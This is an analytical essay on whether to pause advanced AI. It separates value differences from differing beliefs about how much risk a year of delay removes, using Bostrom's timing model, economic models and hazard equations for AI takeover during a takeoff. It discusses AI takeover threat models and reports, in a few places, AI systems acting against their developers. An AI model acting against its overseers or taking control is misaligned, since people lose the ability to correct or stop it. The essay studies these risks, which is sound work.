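# Pausing AI: telling a difference in values from a difference in beliefs about how much risk delay removes

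## What goes into a verdict to pause or proceed

To pause AI is to stop building or releasing the most capable systems for a while. One company might do it alone, a government might order it, or several countries might agree on it. The argument is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and about superintelligence, which would do that work far better than anyone. Some researchers think such systems could kill everyone or take control of the world for good, and that more time for safety research would make this less likely. Other people, including many who share this worry, expect the same systems to cure diseases and slow or reverse ageing, in which case people die every day because the systems don't exist yet.

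In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but it also means more days on which the disease can kill, and Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day worldwide. Not everybody accepts his assumption that a successful operation cures the patient, but the tradeoff still applies to superintelligence. Launching it later may be safer, while people go on dying in the meantime and the benefits arrive late.

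In this comparison, the launch is the point at which people fully deploy an AI system powerful enough to cause or avert catastrophe. Real systems will probably arrive in stages, as Bostrom concedes, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see.

People who disagree about the launch date tend to blame the disagreement on each other's character. Those who would launch call the others timid or indifferent to people dying now, and are called reckless in return. These judgments may sometimes be right, but a verdict depends on at least six inputs, and about half of them are beliefs about the world.

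### Beliefs and values

| Input | Belief or value? | What favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability if the launch happens now | Belief | A higher probability |
| Risk removed per year of delay | Belief | A larger reduction |
| Cost of a year's delay | Belief about what people lose, value in how much the loss matters | A lower cost |
| Discount rate | Value | Depends on how much better life after launch would be |
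| Risk aversion | Value | More of it, if delay makes the launch safer |
| Whose interests count | Value | Counting future generations |

The catastrophe probability, the chance that launching at a given date ends in disaster, is the input that gets into the news, usually as "p(doom)". The figures in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) include 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Such figures do not all refer to the same outcome, since some people mean human extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton thinks anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. A p(doom) alone also doesn't show how much safer a launch would be one year later.

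The risk removed per year of delay is the number of percentage points that one more year takes off the probability of catastrophe. A person's estimate of it is separate from their estimate of that probability. Someone who puts catastrophe at 80% may also think that safety research is making no progress, so a year of delay would remove no risk. Another person may put it at 10% and think a year of testing would fix most of the remaining problems.

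The two quantities are still linked, because delay cannot remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 4% cannot expect any pause to lower it by ten points. So it often helps to state the gain as a fraction of the remaining risk, which is the rate of safety progress. At a rate of 20% a year, someone who starts from 10% expects the first year to remove 2 points, and someone who starts from 4% expects it to remove 0.8. They agree about the research, but the second person expects less than half the gain from that year because they think a launch today would be less dangerous.

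A pause could also increase risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might push work into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumps suddenly when the pause ends instead of rising gradually. Someone who thinks these outcomes are likely could rate catastrophe as quite probable and still oppose a pause on safety grounds.

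The effect of a year's delay on risk also depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects a pause to improve safety most once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then test that system and use it in their own work. People who seem to disagree about how much risk a year of delay removes may therefore have different years in mind.

One of the values is the discount rate, which here means pure time preference, or how much less per year someone cares about a benefit only because it comes later. In Bostrom's analysis, impatience can favour either waiting or launching early. It favours waiting if a good launch only makes life longer, since most of the extra years are far in the future and the risk of dying from the launch is near. If a good launch also makes life much better, impatience can favour launching early.

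Risk aversion is a preference for a safer prospect over a riskier one whose average outcome is the same or somewhat better. Bostrom's example is a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you on tails. Few people would take the bet, even though their average remaining lifespan would be the same if they did.

The verdict also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. On an impersonal view, possible future people matter too, so the loss from extinction includes everyone alive and all the lives that would have followed. Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. The choice makes a large difference because a year's delay would do very little harm to future generations, perhaps giving them a slightly later start, whereas extinction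 would prevent them from existing.

### The break-even calculation

For people alive today, a simple sum turns these inputs into a verdict. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) gives 63 million deaths in 2025 among about 8.2 billion people, or about 0.77%. The share rises slowly among people already alive, because they get older and nobody new joins them, so 0.7 to 1% is a fair range for the next few years.

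Suppose that a good launch would save everyone who lives to see it, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Write *p* for the catastrophe probability if the launch happens now, *q* for the probability if it happens in a year, and *d* for the share of people who die in between. A person picked at random has a chance of 1 − *p* of coming through a launch today. If the launch waits a year, that person must first survive the year and then survive the launch, and the chance of doing both is (1 − *d*) × (1 − *q*). Waiting is better when the second number is larger, which works out as:

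*p* − *q* > *d* × (1 − *q*)

The left side is the risk that a year of delay removes, and the right side is the break-even reduction, the smallest reduction that makes the delay worthwhile. When the probability of catastrophe is low, the break-even reduction is close to the annual death rate, so a year of delay has to remove roughly 0.7 to 1 percentage points of extinction risk. It shrinks as the danger grows, because more of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. With the 2025 death rate, the break-even reduction is 0.70 points for someone who starts from a 10% risk and about 0.39 points for someone who starts from 50%.

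The sum leaves out some things, including the year of ordinary life that everyone gets before facing the gamble. This year hardly matters if a good launch brings enormously long lives. Bostrom estimates that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, in which case one ordinary year lowers the bar by only 1/1,400, or 0.07 percentage points. But if a good launch would give each person 100 more years, the ordinary year is worth a full point. That outweighs the deaths during the delay, so waiting is better even if it removes no risk. The familiar bar of 0.7 to 1 points therefore already depends on a strong belief about what AI will do for medicine.

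People can also disagree about which death rate to use. Bostrom's timing model uses a flat 2.5% a year, derived from an average of 40 years left to live. At that rate, a delay has to remove more risk to be justified than it would at the current death rate. Waiting would also do more harm if it prolonged illness and poverty that AI might have relieved.

### The same two verdicts from different causes

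Suppose Ana and Ben both care only about people alive today, don't discount the future, and are neutral about risk. Both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. Ana thinks a year of safety work would cut that risk by a fifth, to 8%, while Ben thinks it would cut it by a twentieth, to 9.5%.

Ana and Ben each expect 90% of living people to survive if the launch happens now. If it waits a year, Ana expects about 91.3% to survive and Ben about 89.8%. In Ana's estimate the delay saves some 106 million lives on average, and in Ben's it loses some 16 million. Ana therefore favors pausing and Ben favors proceeding, even though they have the same values and the same p(doom). They disagree only about what a year's delay would do, and their estimates differ by one and a half percentage points.

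Suppose Ana now accepts Ben's estimate that a year's delay would remove 0.5 points of risk, but also starts counting future generations. Ben still says proceed. For Ana, extinction is now a greater loss than before, while the loss from waiting has hardly changed, so Ana's break-even reduction falls. If Ana gives all future generations together only about 40% of the weight of the people now alive, 0.5 points is enough to justify a pause, and most people who take the impersonal view seriously would give them much more weight than that. So Ana again says pause, and the two disagree as before, but this time because their values differ.

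Risk aversion could also have led to the verdict to pause. By Ben's estimate, a one-year pause would result in 16 million more deaths on average, but it would slightly lower the chance that everyone dies, in exchange for a steady and nearly certain number of ordinary deaths. Someone who especially dreads everyone dying might accept that exchange without giving any weight to future people.

An onlooker who hears only "pause" and "proceed" cannot tell these cases apart. A verdict shows only whether the risk someone thinks delay removes is above or below their break-even reduction, not how far apart the two numbers are or which one is unusual. Asking for a p(doom) doesn't help either, since Ana and Ben both say 10% in every case.

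### Two ways to misread a verdict

One error is to mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in values. In the first version of the story, Ben doubts that a year of delay would remove much risk. He looks callous to anyone who assumes that it obviously would, because only someone who didn't mind extinction could turn down such a large reduction in risk. The opposite error is possible in the second version, where the two differ in values. A well-meaning friend might spend months collecting evidence on how fast safety research advances, present it to both of them, and find that they accept all of it and still disagree.

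Two commenters on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), a post arguing against relying on governments to control AI, came close to the first error but avoided it. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected to delay on explicitly moral grounds, saying that morality may be partial and expressing no strong urge to sacrifice loved ones for a slightly better chance that the species survives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked whether Barnett would then favour a pause of one year but not of ten. Barnett replied that it depended on what the year would achieve.

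Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, enough to justify it even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. Barnett's own p(doom) was not much above 10%, which made it hard to believe that any intervention could help that much. Barnett proposed the yearly death rate, then about 0.7%, as the threshold for a one-year pause, and Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right one for people who mostly care about those now alive. Barnett thought a pause might meet it, but doubted the mechanisms people had offered. Their values probably differed somewhat, since Barnett also thought that AIs with aims unlike ours would have moral worth, which makes a takeover less bad. But their disagreement about the one-year pause was over what it would achieve.

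Milton Friedman (1966) addressed the same confusion in economics. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, he judged that most disputes over economic policy among disinterested citizens came from different predictions rather than different basic values. Supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both wanted workers to earn a living wage, but they disagreed about whether the law would reduce poverty or put people out of work. Friedman thought that even disputes over how to smooth out booms and slumps, where the two sides seem to want different things, came mainly from different views of what causes the swings and how government action affects them. He acknowledged that his judgment about the source of these disputes was itself a factual claim, and it may not hold for AI.

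The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Evidence can narrow a belief gap, at least in principle, but a value gap calls for moral argument, a compromise or a vote. Friedman put it more harshly, calling differences in basic values ones "about which men can ultimately only fight". If Ana and Ben have a belief gap, arguing about each other's morals wastes the chance to find out who is right. More safety data won't settle a value gap between them, and waiting for it postpones a negotiation they need to have anyway.

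In practice, differences in values are harder to separate from differences in beliefs. Friedman also warned that people bend their factual conclusions to suit what they already want. Someone who dreads extinction may readily believe that delay reduces the risk, while someone with a dying parent may be quick to doubt it. Evidence is also hard to get, since nobody can launch a superintelligence twice, a year apart, and compare the results.

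Several kinds of evidence are available. Formal models can show which inputs could change a verdict, and how much they would have to change. Work on safety productivity, meaning how much protection a given amount of time and effort in safety research produces, bears directly on how much risk a year of delay might remove. Some people have stated their own numbers publicly, a few with reasons, and in some written disputes one side pressed the other for numbers. Surveys and experiments can test whether people who disagree about pausing also disagree about what delay would do.

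## What timing models show: different causes, same verdict

The break-even calculation compares a launch today with a launch in a year. Someone who waits that year faces the same choice again, with a lower catastrophe probability and fewer people left alive to benefit, so they need a rule for when to stop waiting. Bostrom derives one from a model simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows that different causes can lead to the same verdict.

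### The model

Before launch, everyone faces the same yearly risk of death, *m*₀, which is Bostrom's flat 2.5%, or 1/40. After a successful launch the risk drops to *m*₁ = 1/1400, in line with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same fraction *g* every year, where *g* is the rate of safety progress. After *t* years it is

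*P* = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*), with *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

The rate *r* is *g* converted to continuous compounding. The two are close when progress is slow (10% a year gives *r* = 0.105) and differ more when it is fast (50% a year gives *r* = 0.69).

If the launch happens at time *t*, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) / *m*₁

The first part is ordinary life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is the one that makes the total largest. A discount rate *ρ* is simply added to both death rates, because caring 3% less about each later year has the same effect on the sum as adding 3% to the yearly risk of death.

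To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer, and measure everything as a fraction of what a successful launch is worth to someone who is alive for it. Each year of waiting costs (*m*₀ + *ρ*) × (1 − *P*), since death and discounting eat into the prize, but only in the cases where there would have been a prize. In return, safety work adds *rP*, and the extra year of ordinary life adds *m*₁ + *ρ*. The gains exceed the cost for as long as *P* is higher than

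launch threshold = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

The launch threshold is the catastrophe probability at or below which it is best to stop waiting. If today's probability is already that low, the model recommends launching now. Otherwise it recommends waiting until the probability has fallen to the threshold, which takes

delay = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ / launch threshold)

For example, with safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the threshold is 18.6%, so someone who starts from a 20% risk should wait about eight months.

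### Impatience and faith in safety research

The discount rate *ρ* is a value judgment and *r* is a belief about research, but they appear in the threshold formula only as a sum. Raising *ρ* by five percentage points therefore moves the threshold exactly as far as raising *r* by 0.05.

| Rate of safety progress | Discount rate | Launch threshold | Verdict at 20% risk | Verdict at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
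| 5% | 0% | 31.8% | Launch now | Wait 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0% | 18.6% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 5% | 5% | 19.2% | Wait 9 months | Wait 18.6 years |
| 5.4% | 5% | 18.6% | Wait 16 months | Wait 17.8 years |

Under the model, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, expects safety work to remove 5% of the risk a year, and doesn't discount should launch. The verdict changes to "wait" if this person expects safety work to remove 10% of the risk a year, or still expects 5% but discounts at 5% a year.

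At 20% risk with no discounting, a year of delay has to remove about 1.9 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. Safety progress of 5% a year removes only about 1.0 points, but progress of 10% a year removes 2.1, which is enough. Discounting at 5% makes delay worthwhile even with 5% progress, because it lowers the reduction needed to 0.9 points while the gain stays at 1.0. Discounting favours waiting here because, in this version of the model, life after launch is longer but no better.

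### Telling the two apart

We can tell these causes apart if we know both a person's threshold and their preferred delay, but not from the verdict or the threshold alone. The two rows of the table with a threshold of 18.6% describe people who would launch at the same level of risk. The one who expects 10% progress a year thinks the risk will fall from 50% to that level in about 9 years, while the one who expects 5.4% thinks it will take about 18.

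That suggests asking three questions. How likely is catastrophe if the launch happens today? How low would that probability have to be before you would launch? And how long would you be prepared to wait for it? The answers give the two unknowns:

*r* = ln(risk today / launch threshold) / delay

*ρ* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / launch threshold − *m*₀ − *r*

If someone answers 50%, 18.6% and 9.4 years, *r* is 0.105, or 10% progress a year, and the discount rate is roughly zero. If the third answer is 17.8 years instead, *r* is 0.056 and the discount rate is 5%.

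The questions don't work on someone who would launch today, because a delay of zero shows only that the risk is already below the threshold. It may help to ask how long that person would wait if the risk were 50%.

The formula for *ρ* also rests on many more assumptions than the formula for *r*. The formula for *r* assumes only that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year and that the person would really launch on reaching the stated threshold. The constant fraction is already a strong assumption, and Bostrom drops it in a later version of the model where progress comes in phases. The formula for *ρ* also assumes that the person accepts Bostrom's two death rates, is neutral about risk, expects life after launch to be longer but no better, and counts only people alive today. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the value of *ρ* will be wrong too.

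Someone who cares a great deal about future generations will insist on a very low launch threshold. The formula has no term for future generations, so fitting it to that threshold gives a high discount rate, *ρ*, and the person who cares most about the distant future can look the most impatient. A high *ρ* is better read as a sign that something other than safety progress is making the person cautious than as a measurement of time preference.

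I also doubt that many people have a launch threshold in mind before they're asked for one. One way to check is to ask them directly how much risk they expect the next year of work to remove. If their answer is far from the computed *r*, they are either using a different model or haven't yet reasoned much about the question.

### Where intuition misleads

In the model, expecting faster progress in safety research lengthens the best pause up to a point, then shortens it. At 50% risk and with no discounting, someone who expects progress of 1% a year should launch at once, because people would die much faster than the risk would fall. The best delay is longest, at a little over nine and a half years, when expected progress is roughly 8% a year. At 10% a year it is about 9 years, and at 50% it is about 4, because the work is soon done.

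Two people can want the same pause while holding opposite beliefs about how quickly safety work reduces risk. If the initial risk is 50%, a delay of 3.9 years is best both for someone who thinks safety work removes half the remaining risk each year and for someone who thinks it removes 2.9% of it. The first expects to launch at a risk of 3.4%. The second expects to launch at 45%, because the small improvement still to come isn't worth the deaths during a longer delay. If both signed a petition for a four-year pause, nobody could tell from their signatures that they disagree about how much safety work achieves. Good news about safety research could also make a supporter of a long pause want a shorter one.

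Discounting misleads in another way, since its direction depends on how good life after launch will be. Bostrom calculates the best delay with and without an improvement in the quality of life. These are his results for a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year:

| Discount rate | Life after launch is no better | Life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Wait 10.4 years | Wait 7.7 years |
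| 3% | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 5% | Wait 12.5 years | Wait 5.7 years |

More impatience means a longer wait in the middle column and a shorter one in the right-hand column. Delay postpones the possible catastrophe, but if life gets much better after launch, it also postpones that improvement, which an impatient person minds.

The general formula shows where the switch happens. If a year after launch is worth *k* times as much as a year now, then

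launch threshold = (*m*₀ + *ρ* − (*m*₁ + *ρ*)/*k*) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

Discounting raises this threshold, and so favours launching, when *k* is greater than 1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*r*. With safety progress of 10% a year, this requires life after launch to be only 23% better. With progress of 1% a year, it has to be about 3.4 times as good. So whether an impatient person should want AI sooner or later depends partly on their belief about how fast safety research is moving.

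As *k* grows without limit, the threshold approaches (*m*₀ + *ρ*) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*). This stays below 100% while safety work is making progress, so even an infinitely good future doesn't justify launching regardless of the risk. For someone who doesn't discount, the quality of that future hardly matters. At 10% progress, the threshold rises only from 18.6% when life is longer but no better to 19.2% in the limit. Quality matters much more at a discount rate of 5%, where the threshold rises from 13.5% if life after launch is no better to 41.6% in the limit.

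The limit also reverses which belief impatience resembles. Someone who doesn't discount but expects safety progress of only 3.5% a year has the same 41.6% threshold as the impatient person. Impatience therefore looks like pessimism about safety research when life after launch is vastly better, whereas it looked like optimism when life was merely longer. An onlooker can't tell in which direction to correct for someone's impatience without knowing which kind of future that person expects.

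Risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk of catastrophe less than one might expect, at least in the form Bostrom uses. Suppose the only options are to launch now or never. For someone who wants the longest life on average, launching is better as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. Bostrom then lets each extra year matter somewhat less than the one before, with a curvature of *γ* = 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life. This lowers the limit to 1 − (40/1400)^0.74, or about 93%.

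The same curvature can still change a verdict in the timing model. With a 3% discount rate, 10% safety progress and life after launch twice as good, it changes "launch now" to a 1.1-year wait if the starting risk is 20%, and lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the starting risk is 50%. But it represents only caution about how long one's own life will be, not any special dread of everyone dying together, which could lower the threshold a good deal further.

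### The death rate

Of the inputs so far, the annual death rate, *m*₀, looks the least controversial, but it has a very large effect. Bostrom's own count of daily deaths implies a rate of about 0.75% a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. Assuming 10% safety progress and no discounting, using 0.75% lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to 6.0%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should then wait more than 11 years instead of 8 months. With 5% progress, they should wait almost 11 years instead of launching now.

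A flat 2.5% gives the right average for the years people have left, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most come late in life. A rate of 0.75% is much more accurate for a delay of a year or two, but too low for one of several decades. Using a flat 1% to allow roughly for ageing over a delay of about a decade gives a wait of eight and a half years in the first example.

People can also reasonably disagree about the future death rate. Better medicine could lower it without any launch, and a war or an engineered pandemic could raise it. These are factual questions, but a questioner who overlooks them will mistake disagreements about them for differences in values. Suppose someone doesn't discount, expects 10% safety progress a year and uses a death rate of 0.75%. Starting from 50% risk, this person names a threshold of 6.0% and a delay of 20 years. A questioner who assumes a death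 rate of 2.5% will infer the right rate of safety progress but a discount rate of 27% a year. The difference in assumed death rates would make the person seem almost incapable of caring about the next decade.

### When values settle the matter

So far only people alive today have counted. On the impersonal view, which also counts future lives, the size of the reduction in risk matters far less. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian who gives future lives full weight, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk here covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The figure is so large because galaxies last for billions of years, and starting to settle them a few decades late would lose only a tiny share of the life they could support.

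By this comparison, the break-even reduction in risk for a year of delay is less than one part in a billion. Consider two people who hold this view and both put the catastrophe probability at 20%. One thinks safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and the other thinks it removes 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but both favor waiting, because even the lower one is some 20,000 times the break-even reduction. On the person-affecting view, the same disagreement would put them on opposite sides if *m*₀ were 2.5%. A year of delay would then have to remove 1.9 percentage points of risk to break even, and the first person expects it to remove 2.1 points while the second expects 0.002.

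This result depends on valuing a life equally whenever it is lived. Suppose nearly all the value comes after launch and someone discounts it at 1% a year. A year of delay then reduces the expected value of the future by 1%, so at 20% risk, that year must cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. For people alive today, at the actual death rate and without discounting, the break-even reduction is only about 0.5 points. Counting future generations makes someone more willing to wait only if they don't discount those generations much.

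Many people presumably hold a mixture of the two views. A reader of Bostrom's paper calculated the best delay if people are willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. At 20% risk and 10% safety progress, that willingness lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 11 years.

On the undiscounted impersonal view, then, almost any net reduction in existential risk justifies a delay, and what remains to dispute is whether there is one. The word "net" matters, because other dangers continue during the wait. A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, weighs exactly this: the risk of the launch against the background risk that something else destroys humanity first. If the launch risk falls at a constant rate, the best moment comes when it reaches

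background extinction risk / (background extinction risk + *r*)

This is Bostrom's limiting formula without discounting, but with the yearly chance that everyone dies in place of the yearly chance that any one person does. With 10% safety progress, the threshold is 19.2% for a yearly death rate of 2.5%, but 0.9% for a yearly background extinction risk of 0.1%. That substitution accounts for much of the difference between the two moral views. To lower total risk, delay still has to remove more AI risk than it adds in risk from other causes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly states that delay tends to lower total risk if AI accounts for a large part of it, and to raise it otherwise.

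Some economists doubt that slowing technology makes humanity safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a model in which the yearly danger depends on the level of technology. If the danger never falls towards zero as technology advances, catastrophe is eventually certain, whatever the speed. If it does, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, which lowers the total risk even when it raises the risk for the next few years. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, which usually strengthens the effect.

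A supporter of a pause has two replies, both of which draw on Trammell and Aschenbrenner. First, their main result concerns speeding up all technology together, and they say it doesn't carry over to advancing some technologies without others, as would happen if powerful AI were paused while safety research continued. Second, they also consider dangers that come from developing something new rather than from living with it afterwards. If each such step carries a fixed risk, taking it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Launching a superintelligence looks more like one of these steps, and the case for delay is that the step gets safer with time, so the argument again depends on *r*. Two people who both give future generations full weight can therefore reach opposite verdicts, because one thinks *r* is positive and the other thinks a pause would add more danger than it removes.

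*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) models the trade-off without a rate of safety progress. Society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs. The best choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and people will tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Waiting does not make the AI safer, so the model can show why two people with different values disagree, but it cannot represent a disagreement about what delay achieves.

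Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones adds that possibility, along with some growth that doesn't depend on AI. In one exercise, AI produces 30% growth a year at an extinction risk of 1% a year, and a six-month pause cuts that risk by either a twentieth or a tenth. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. Here too, changing either a value or a belief could change the verdict from "proceed" to "pause".

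### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

Economists face this difficulty in many other settings. They usually infer what people want from what people choose, which works well when everyone knows what each option will lead to. But Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that when outcomes are uncertain, the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (selfish or fair) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including a selfish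 player who thinks the other will probably reject anything much smaller.

His other example is closer to the argument about pausing. Economists who study why young people go to college have to assume something about what those people expect to earn. Suppose a researcher assumes that students consider their own ability when forming these expectations, but they actually ignore it. Their choices will then seem to have little to do with the rewards, and the researcher may conclude that they don't care about earnings, though they may care a great deal. Anyone who thought Ben was callous in the earlier example, because they assumed he expected a year of delay to remove a lot of risk, would be making the same mistake.

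Economists usually take the shortcut of assuming that people's expectations are correct, so that only their preferences remain to be found. Manski considers this implausible in most cases, because ordinary people face the same gaps in the data as the economists who study them. The assumption would be even harder to defend for superintelligence, because nobody has data on past launches.

Decision theorists studying state-dependent utility have found a further problem. A person making a risky choice multiplies the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, and only the products affect the decision. If they halve every catastrophe probability and also regard catastrophe as roughly twice as bad, their choices need not change. The standard way to separate probability from value is to offer bets, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens. That assumption fails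 for extinction because nobody would be left to collect, so a person's refusal to bet on extinction is almost no evidence of how likely they think it is.

Manski proposes asking people directly for their expectations, as probabilities, and combining the answers with data on what they choose. He accepts that some people's beliefs may be too vague for a single number, and suggests letting them give a range. For example, a person might reasonably say that a year's delay would remove between zero and three points of risk. If the break-even reduction is one point, that person can't yet tell from their beliefs whether to wait.

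## Models and measurements of how much safety a year of delay produces

Narrowing a range like that requires estimating four things: how long an announced pause would actually delay dangerous AI, which may be much shorter than its stated length; how much of the extra time researchers would spend on safety; how much their work would lower the risk; and how well what they learn from today's systems would apply to stronger ones. These factors multiply, so two people who agree about three of them can still disagree tenfold about what a year of delay achieves.

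Forecasters have modelled the length of the delay in some detail, but estimates of how much safety it produces rest almost entirely on judgment. A few recent experiments offer evidence, but they test something easier to measure than catastrophe risk.

### How long a pause really delays dangerous AI

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by six weeks while continuing other research. Anthropic would also try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop stronger ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects of both measures using the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how fast AI will develop. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland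 thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. If it stayed in force while AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay these two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

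Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping research on stronger models at 15% of a company's computing power, from January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (AI research speeding itself up) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement.

Some data supports the link between computing power and capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each time training compute grows by a given factor, the length of the tasks a model can complete grows by a roughly constant factor, about the same in both families. This relationship may change once AI does most of the research, which is the period that matters here.

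The gap between an announced pause and the real delay affects the pause's harms as well as its benefits. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a critic who assumes the six-week pause delays the launch by six weeks will attribute about 7 million deaths to it. If the launch moves by only two or three days, the figure is 340,000 to 510,000. The safety gain needn't shrink in the same proportion, because a company can give its safety researchers the freed computing power for the whole six weeks. So a supporter and a critic of such a pause may agree about what a real year of delay would do, and disagree only about how much delay the announced pause would cause.

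### Safety knowledge and two kinds of danger

The remaining links are harder to quantify. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) connects them in one set of equations, using an economist's model of a leading AI company. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which takes 18 months at full speed.

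Bostrom's model concentrates the danger in a single launch. In Gan's, catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, can happen in any month of the takeoff, and the catastrophe probability covers the whole period. The monthly hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the strongest model, running from 0 to 1, and speed is how much *F* rises in a month. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of operating a model that strong for a month, which Gan calls state hazard. State hazard accumulates over time because the longer developers run a model, the more chances it has to act against them. The term with *k*(*F*) is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Total step hazard depends on how far capability advances, and a slower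 advance doesn't reduce it.

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against both kinds of danger. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model, and of every later model if the knowledge carries over. Hazards add up month by month, and if they total *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

If safety research produces no knowledge, slower development adds risk because people spend longer at each dangerous level of technology, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain. In Gan's scenario, limiting research on stronger models to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Allowing the company to do research only with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes late in the takeoff, when operating a model is most dangerous.

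Even in this case, where the research is worthless, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability by 4.7 percentage points. This is because the first model is fairly safe to operate and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. The result depends on Gan's assumption that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. People who worry about a sudden jump in capability after a pause reject that assumption.

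### Where the figure of 8.3% a month comes from

Gan needs a number for how much protection a month of safety research produces, but says nobody has measured it in units of hazard. The model's number comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which hypothetical independent assessors estimate the risk each AI company creates so that the government can cap it. The assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

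To convert these two judgments into a monthly rate, Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. During the pause, total computing power stays constant and safety research keeps its usual share of it, which is 5% in the scenario. Development then continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40% probability to 0.511. Waiting itself adds only 0.018, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The knowledge gained in the pause must therefore cut the hazard of the takeoff from 1.386 to 0.493, or 35.6% of what it was. To achieve this in 12 months, each month must cut all later hazard by 8.3%.

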